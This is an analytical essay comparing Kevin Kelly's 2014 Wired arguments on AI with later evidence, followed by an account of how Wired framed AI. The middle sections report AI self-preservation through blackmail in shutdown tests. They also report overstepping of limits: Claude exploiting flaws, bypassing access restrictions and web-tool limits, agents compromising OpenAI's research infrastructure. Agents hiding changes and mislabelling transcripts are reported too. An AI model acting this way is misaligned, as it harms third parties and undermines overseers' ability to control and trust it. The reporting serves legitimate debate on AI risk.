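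METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and about every 131 days since 2023. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives 129 days as of October 2026, with a plausible range of 104 to 158. At that rate the horizon grows about sevenfold in a year. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows how a forecaster can underestimate this growth. Its median guess for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours early in the year.

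METR's most recent figures are also its least certain. It warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it has few tasks that the latest models fail. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected as illegitimate at least 16 percent of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours, and that the newest models have no published horizon. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are neater than ordinary work. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test. It also found exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons differed widely.

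Kelly could reply that the length of a task is not a measure of intelligence. He had even allowed that AI's usefulness might be growing exponentially "if we could measure that", and METR's horizon is arguably a measure of usefulness. The equation that Mertens and colleagues fitted also supports him in part, since every tenfold increase in computing adds the same amount to a model's transformed test score. Progress can look steady on one scale and exponential on another. But Kelly used his claim about intelligence to conclude that people had decades to adjust, and that does not follow from the lack of a way to measure intelligence. A machine that can do a day's skilled work when its predecessor could do only an hour's may call for new safeguards, regardless of how much its intelligence has changed.

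### Correcting an AI that misbehaves

Kelly called the danger of bad decisions by AI "an engineering problem". As far as he could tell, no AI had yet made a decision that its creators regretted, and if one did, they would change its algorithms. MIRI replied with the example of the firm Knight Capital, whose own automated trading programs had nearly bankrupted it. That was a good example of software acting too fast for people to intervene, though it is debatable whether a trading program makes "decisions" in Kelly's sense.

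Recent language models offer better tests. In 2025 Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 in a simulated company where, in one run, internal emails suggested that it would soon be shut down. The model threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair. The Jerusalem Post reports blackmail and similar misconduct in up to 96 percent of the tested scenarios, and similar behaviour in other companies' models. Anthropic later traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, and said it had eliminated the problem in newer models, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*.

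This is the kind of repair Kelly had in mind. It also complicates the apparent support for Bostrom. If Claude was imitating stories about machines that fight for survival, it may not have reasoned that survival would serve its goals. The danger could be much the same, but its cause would be different and perhaps easier to remove.

The repair did not cover everything. On its alignment blog, Anthropic describes newer test cases in which agents altered records, hid a change to a program, mislabelled a transcript and coached a person to act for them. Kelly's phrase "change their algorithms" makes the job sound easier than it is. No programmer wrote the network's behaviour line by line, so developers usually have to retrain the model and then look for failures in situations they had not thought to test.

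Some failures also happened outside simulations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged that the real-world impact was minimal and that the behaviour was much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported that summer.

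Anthropic found that in those earlier incidents Claude had stayed within its assigned exercises, had never tried to hide the evidence, and had sometimes tried to stop. But when researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, Claude Mythos 5 still went ahead with offensive actions. This looks more like recklessness in pursuit of a task than a plan to gain power.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after the October findings. Restricting a system is quicker than reprogramming it, and so far developers have been able to do it. Kelly was right that developers would find faults and correct many of them. But his confidence that they could always do so is based on systems too weak to stop them, and Bostrom would also expect correction to work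 on such systems.

### Self-improvement and locking people out

Kelly found it hard to imagine how an AI might prevent people from altering it. He thought engineers would have no reason to build a program that nobody could alter, and he could not see what an AI would gain by making itself unalterable. It "could just as likely" decide to let anyone change it, he thought. MIRI replied that the possibilities are not equally likely if one of them serves almost every goal and the others do not, which is the same reason the pi machine has for protecting its goal.

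Kelly's comparison with the human mind partly supports MIRI. He noted that people cannot easily rewrite their "core mental code", and suggested that evolution had made this difficult because meddling with it was a disadvantage. He conceded that AIs "may need the same self-protection".

He described self-reprogramming as something AIs might do "on their own". Companies have since taken a more deliberate approach by building AI to help develop its successors. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every workday of human labour in the research organisation. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

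People still set the research priorities at OpenAI and decide which ideas to pursue. More than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed a person to intervene at least once, and very little of what the agents produced was high-level planning. Hours of agent work are also a poor measure of the speed of progress, which depends on computing power and on the steps that agents do badly. The agents are still some way from Hawking's machine that redesigns itself ever faster. But OpenAI writes that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to full self-improvement while keeping AI aligned with human intentions.

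On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down the service it used for training and paused some training for two weeks. People could still switch the system off, which counts in Kelly's favour. A later restriction had a less reassuring effect. When OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model in August, computing for training experiments on that class of model fell by 59.2 percent in a week, but increased work on other models offset about 85 percent of the drop.

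Kelly's reply also left out competition. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, which is close to what Musk had suggested at MIT. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some training and delayed some releases, but that neither was stopping. Kelly had asked why an engineer would build an AI that people could not alter, but an engineer competing with other companies might unintentionally build one that people cannot reliably control.

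### Teaching machines ethics

Kelly's fourth claim was more a recommendation than a forecast. He wrote that human ethics are "sloppy, slippery, inconsistent", and that teaching machines how to behave will force people to think more clearly about what they believe. A driver has no better answer than a self-driving car to the question of whom to hit when a collision is unavoidable.

Kelly and Bostrom were closer here than Kelly's tone suggests. Kelly wrote that without teaching and guidance, AIs "would be scary, even with minimal levels of smartness", which fits the view that intelligence does not bring good goals. The blackmail tests also support Kelly's view that teaching matters, if Anthropic is right that Claude picked up bad behaviour from human writing. But people can keep teaching a machine only if it keeps accepting correction, so the opportunity depends on Kelly's second and third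 claims.

### Kelly since 2014

Kelly (2015) next turned to superhuman intelligence in *Call Them Artificial Aliens*, arguing that human intelligence is only one of many possible kinds. He suggested inventing "intermediate intelligences" to help design others that people could not design alone. He did not discuss how anyone would check the results for safety.

In 2017 Kelly developed the theme in an essay for the online magazine Backchannel. The essay's subtitle called superhuman AI a "myth". He wrote that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He also argued that neither human nor machine minds are truly general, that cost would limit attempts to copy human thinking in other materials, that intelligence cannot grow without limit, and that progress depends on more than intelligence.

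Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* answered that all of this could be true and superintelligence could still exist, since a machine does not have to be human-like or unlimited to outperform people. The reply compared intelligence to playing center field in baseball, which takes running, throwing, hitting and other skills. Every major-league center fielder is better than an ordinary person at each of them, so it makes sense to call the professional the better player. A reader objected that people understand the skills of baseball much better than the components of intelligence. That makes comparing intelligence harder, but not "meaningless". The reply also predicted that machines would overtake people gradually, in one dimension after another, so there would be no single moment to sound an alarm.

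Kelly has changed his mind very little. In The Technium's *Artificial Intelligences, So Far* (2025), a memo he wrote in November 2024 and posted the following August, he repeated that "the only exponential in AI is in its input" and concluded that "we have time". He added a second reason, that companies are slow to adopt new technology. He thought they would take five to ten years to absorb existing AI, even if it never improved. That is a good argument about jobs and offices, but it has little bearing on accidents inside the companies that develop the most capable models, where adoption is fast.

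Kelly is more tentative about what intelligence is. In an interview (Every's *Transcript*), he compared current knowledge of it to Isaac Newton's mistaken ideas about electricity, and guessed that intelligence is a compound of elements nobody has identified yet. This uncertainty is hard to reconcile with his confidence that intelligence is growing slowly.

*Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (Gilman, 2026) contains another conversation with Kelly. It was published in September, the week an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about human extinction. Kelly said that a singularity, a change so large that it reorganises society, becomes visible only afterwards, as with the invention of language. He calls himself a "protopian", someone who expects gradual, uneven improvement that keeps producing new problems. He complained that people expect AI either to make them immortal or to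 kill them all, with "nothing in between". That describes some enthusiasts and some pessimists, but not everyone who is worried. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and publicly backed the researcher, put the chance of extinction above 10 percent, which can leave plenty of room for outcomes between immortality and extinction.

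## How Wired presented AI's promise and risk

Kelly mentioned murderous machines only to dismiss them, but he no longer edited Wired, and one essay does not show how the magazine as a whole framed AI. Framing is the choice of what to make prominent, whom to quote and what to treat as the problem. For most of Wired's other AI articles of 2014, the evidence is a short notice on someone else's website. A notice can show what an article was about and sometimes whom it quoted, but the article may well have discussed dangers that the notice leaves out.

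### Profiles of the builders

In January 2014 Wired published a profile of Hinton. *Geoffrey Hinton brings deep learning to Google* (Payne, 2014) reprinted a passage about the 1980s, when computers were too slow for neural networks and the AI community "turned its back on them". The passage ends, "But a few resolute researchers carried on." It presents slow computers and faint-hearted colleagues as the obstacles and success as the happy ending. It doesn't mention what might go wrong afterwards.

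Another Wired piece, *Google’s Grand Plan to Make Your Brain Irrelevant*, summarises what appears to be the same profile of Hinton by the magazine's Daniela Hernandez. The headline is a joke about people becoming unnecessary, and the summary treats the machine's independence as the goal. Hernandez wrote that deep learning "aims to free machines from the need for human intervention". She meant that a machine would learn to recognise what it sees and hears without people telling it. Bostrom worried about a much stronger kind of independence, in which people can no longer correct the machine.

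The magazine's March 2013 report on Google's purchase of Hinton's company quoted someone outside Google, but he was an admirer. This was Lazowska, the professor who credited deep learning with a revolution in translation. According to UW CSE, he also told Wired that a live demonstration of English-to-Chinese speech translation by Microsoft's head of research was "one of many things made possible by Hinton's work".

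Courant Institute's *Profile of Yann LeCun* announces Wired's profile of him in one undated sentence, which describes it as an "in-depth" piece about his work on backpropagation and deep learning. It is unclear from this sentence whom the magazine quoted or whether anyone raised a concern.

In July 2014 Wired reported on Project Adam, a Microsoft system that trained very large neural networks on many ordinary computers working together. According to Microsoft Research's *Project Adam and the Future of Programming* (2014), the technology press took up the project after Harry Shum, a company executive, featured it in a keynote at a Microsoft event. Microsoft also published its own story, based on an interview with two members of the team. A company chooses the subject and timing of such an announcement, though reporters can still be critical of it.

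"Artificial Intelligence Is Changing the World, and Humankind Must Adapt", published on 11 July 2014, came closer to the year's warnings, at least in its title. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed at Oxford, listed the article among its interviews and media appearances, so it probably quoted or mentioned one of the institute's researchers. If so, Wired's readers could have encountered the institute's ideas three weeks before Musk recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter. According to the title, though, humankind must adapt, rather than the companies building AI.

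Hinton, LeCun and the Project Adam team all worked for companies that were competing to develop deep learning. Kelly's optimism therefore fits the documented part of Wired's 2014 coverage. It is harder to tell whether his dismissal of the danger also fits, because the notices show little of the other articles' content.

### Bill Joy and earlier alarms

Wired had also printed warnings from the start. Karpf's guide to the archive begins with a 1993 essay by Mitch Kapor, who hoped the internet would revive democratic ideals but feared that large companies might use it to push addictive, mindless consumption.

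Wired's best-known warning about AI was "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (2000) by Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Karpf calls the essay "iconic" and writes that Joy asked whether AI would replace humanity and what people should do about it. A year earlier, at the height of the dotcom boom, the magazine had run Kelly's "The Roaring Zeros", which Karpf sums up as "Good times are here. They will never leave."

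Wired treated an earlier critic differently. In 1995 Kelly interviewed Kirkpatrick Sale, an author who called for resistance to new technology, and according to Karpf badgered him into betting $1,000 on the state of the world in 25 years. Sale got space in the magazine, but as an opponent for Kelly to beat. Joy was able to set out his own argument, which gives a warning a much better chance of persuading anyone. But Joy's essay was 14 years old when Kelly's appeared in 2014, so someone reading the magazine that year would not have found the two together.

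### The Puerto Rico conference

In January 2015, within three months of Kelly's essay, Wired published a report by Robert McMillan about a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, where AI developers had met some of the people most worried about their work.

The Future of Life Institute, a group set up in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, held the meeting from 2 to 5 January. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, helped fund it. Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) gives the aim as finding research that would increase the benefits of AI "while avoiding pitfalls". The scientific organising committee included all three founders of DeepMind and senior researchers from Google and Microsoft. Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators, attended. Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) also lists a Google employee who was helping write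 the company's "vision and strategy" for AI.

Much of the programme had little to do with extinction. One session covered how to gain the economic benefits of AI without harming workers. Another covered law. According to its description, if self-driving cars halved the 32,000 annual traffic deaths in the United States, their makers could expect 16,000 lawsuits and no thanks. A third session was about how and when human-level AI might arrive. The fourth, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", covered machines that improve themselves ever faster, and whether anyone could contain them. Bostrom and Musk spoke in that session, and Shane Legg, a DeepMind founder, joined the panel.

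CRASSH's *The future of artificial intelligence* describes a published list of research priorities on technical, legal and economic problems, and an open letter calling for AI to be "robust and beneficial". Oxford Martin School's *Ensuring artificial intelligence benefits humanity* reports that Musk signed the letter and promised $10 million for research on AI's safety and future effects.

The conference organisers admitted no journalists, and nobody could pass on another participant's remarks without permission. *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, adds that the organisers kept the event secret until it was over. McMillan presumably had to rely on the published documents and on what participants chose to tell him afterwards.

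NextDraft's newsletter item *Ai Yai Yai* quotes a passage from his report noting that computer vision and speech recognition "are starting to work" and that progress is "making it more urgent to look at this issue". Kelly had looked at much the same successes in October and predicted that AI would become a boring utility. The two articles differed more on what people should do next than on what AI could already do.

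The newsletter NextDraft introduced the report as an explanation of why AI "really worries the world's brightest minds", which makes the conference sound gloomier than its programme. But McMillan's report shows that Wired was willing to publish such concerns. Some of the people building AI had helped to organise the conference, so the report doesn't support a simple contrast between optimistic companies and frightened outsiders.

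### How much AI mattered to the magazine

AI may not have been a main subject for Wired in 2014. In his guide, Karpf picks three articles for each year that best capture the magazine's mood. For 2014 he chose Bill Wasik's prediction that wearable devices would be as big as the smartphone, Gideon Lewis-Kraus's portrait of a struggling start-up and Peter Rubin's account of the Oculus Rift virtual-reality headset. Neural networks first appear on the list in 2016, with Jason Tanz's "The End of Code".

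This is weak evidence because Karpf drew up the list "sort of on a lark" in 2018 after a quick first reading of the archive, and three choices a year leave out nearly everything. The list includes at least five other pieces by Kelly, so a lack of interest in him doesn't explain why his essay is missing. Wired had also published some of the ideas behind the AI revival under other names. In 2008 its editor, Chris Anderson, declared that big data was making theory obsolete, six years before Kelly named data as one of the breakthroughs behind that revival.

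The choices for 2014 suggest that Wired could publish both optimism and doubt. Wasik's forecast proved far too hopeful. Lewis-Kraus described how hard life in a start-up was, and Karpf doubts that Wired would have put such a story on its cover in the 1990s or 2000s.

In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) counted articles with AI as a main subject in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. The number stayed very low from 2010 to 2015, then rose to a peak in 2019. Compared with these newspapers, Wired was early to publish several profiles and a long essay on deep learning.

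### Who gets quoted

Research on later years and other publications helps explain how a magazine's coverage can become optimistic. In 2018 the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism examined eight months of AI reporting in six British outlets. Brennen and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate* concluded that the coverage often amplified companies' self-interested claims and treated AI mainly as a private commercial matter.

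In Nieman Lab's *How uncritical news coverage feeds the AI hype machine* (2024), Nielsen reported that nearly 60 percent of the articles centred on an industry product, initiative or announcement, as reports on Project Adam did. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Wired's British edition was one of the six outlets, according to Wolfson College, Cambridge's *Making Robots Public* (2019). But the percentages combine that edition with outlets as different as the BBC and the Daily Mail, and they cover a period about four years after Kelly's essay.

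Vicsek and her co-authors looked more closely at the connection between sources and tone. Three graduate students read 208 articles that the three American newspapers had published between July 2021 and June 2022, and recorded whether each stressed benefits or costs. Benefits were more prominent in 46 percent of the articles and costs in 37 percent. The differences were much larger when the researchers grouped the articles by source:

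| People quoted in the article | Articles | Share stressing benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the AI product | 52 | 71% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% |
| Only people without a stake, or nobody | 41 | 12% |

A profile of Hinton or a report on a Microsoft launch might easily fall into the first row. However, the table does not prove that the sources caused the tone. The subject may determine both, since reporters go to a product's makers when covering its launch and to critics when covering a scandal. Reporters who quote only interested parties can also still be critical. About a fifth of the articles in the first row stressed costs, because the journalists added their own criticisms.

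Vicsek and colleagues also found that articles about the future tended to be more favourable than those about the present. Only five of the 208 articles were mainly about the future, and four of these stressed benefits. Kelly's essay consisted largely of forecasts, a kind of article the newspapers seldom printed. Such articles lend themselves to optimism because there are no failures to report yet. The comparison is limited because the sample excludes Wired and starts almost seven years after his essay.

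### Counting positive and negative words

Researchers have also studied Wired's own coverage of AI. *Exploring the Relationship between the Coverage of AI in WIRED Magazine* (2024), by a group at the Universitat Politècnica de València, covers 4,265 articles that the magazine published online between January 2018 and April 2023 and tagged "artificial intelligence". The group used two programs that score the emotional tone of words. The simpler one, AFINN, gives each word on its list a value from −5 to +5 and adds up the values:

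article's score = sum of its positive word values + sum of its negative word values

If "breakthrough" counts as +3 and "risk" as −2, an article that uses the first word four times and the second five times scores 12 − 10 = +2. The program therefore classifies the article as positive, even if its argument is that the breakthroughs have created the risk. The other program, VADER, also accounts for punctuation and for words that strengthen or weaken nearby words, but it cannot follow an argument either.

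Most of the articles scored as positive. Those that mentioned AI more often tended to score higher, which the group took as a sign that general talk of AI is more favourable than technical discussion. Another possible explanation is that the scoring relied on a word list that counts "intelligence" as favourable, so every mention of "artificial intelligence" raised the score.

The group also found that the average positive and negative scores both became more extreme over the five years, and interpreted this as growing polarisation. But the scores are totals, so they tend to be more extreme for longer articles, and the same trend could appear without any change in opinion if Wired's articles grew longer. The tag is also an imprecise guide to which articles were about AI, since a quarter of them never used the words "AI" or "artificial intelligence".

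The result is still some evidence that Wired's AI coverage remained favourable in tone, at least in its choice of words. It cannot be applied to 2014, because the study begins more than three years after Kelly's essay. By then the magazine had a different editor and the public had become much more suspicious of technology companies.

### The argument over Wired's lost optimism

Readers disagree about whether the magazine's later, more critical tone was an improvement, but Karpf thinks it was. He praises a 2015 investigation of Silk Road, an illegal online market, for showing parts of the web that Silicon Valley's boosters "usually pretend do not exist", and calls a 2018 article on Facebook's troubles a masterpiece.

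The technology writer Om Malik regrets the change. In *Is Optimism Wired or Tired?*, published on om.co in January 2024, he recalled the excitement of the early issues and complained that Wired had become "just another run-of-the-mill magazine" preoccupied with technology's dark side. He thinks people notice technology's harms but take its benefits, such as online maps, for granted until they break. He therefore believes a writer for a technology magazine should be "biased toward optimism" while staying alert to the dangers.

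A subscriber of about thirty years replied to Malik in the comments that Wired had promised the internet would spread democracy and hydrogen would save the climate. By about 2016, the subscriber wrote, people were using some of the same technologies to undermine democracies, and the magazine had no choice but to report it. Malik conceded that the old optimism had needed "a little dose of reality", but said the magazine had thrown out the good with the bad.

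The Valencia study gives little support to Malik's complaint in the case of AI, since Wired's articles about it used mostly favourable language until at least April 2023. However, Malik was writing about Wired as a whole, and favourable language does not necessarily leave a reader excited about the future. Another reader thought that Wired's recent criticisms were "so shallow" because they showed too little understanding of the technology, and that whether the magazine was optimistic or pessimistic was irrelevant.
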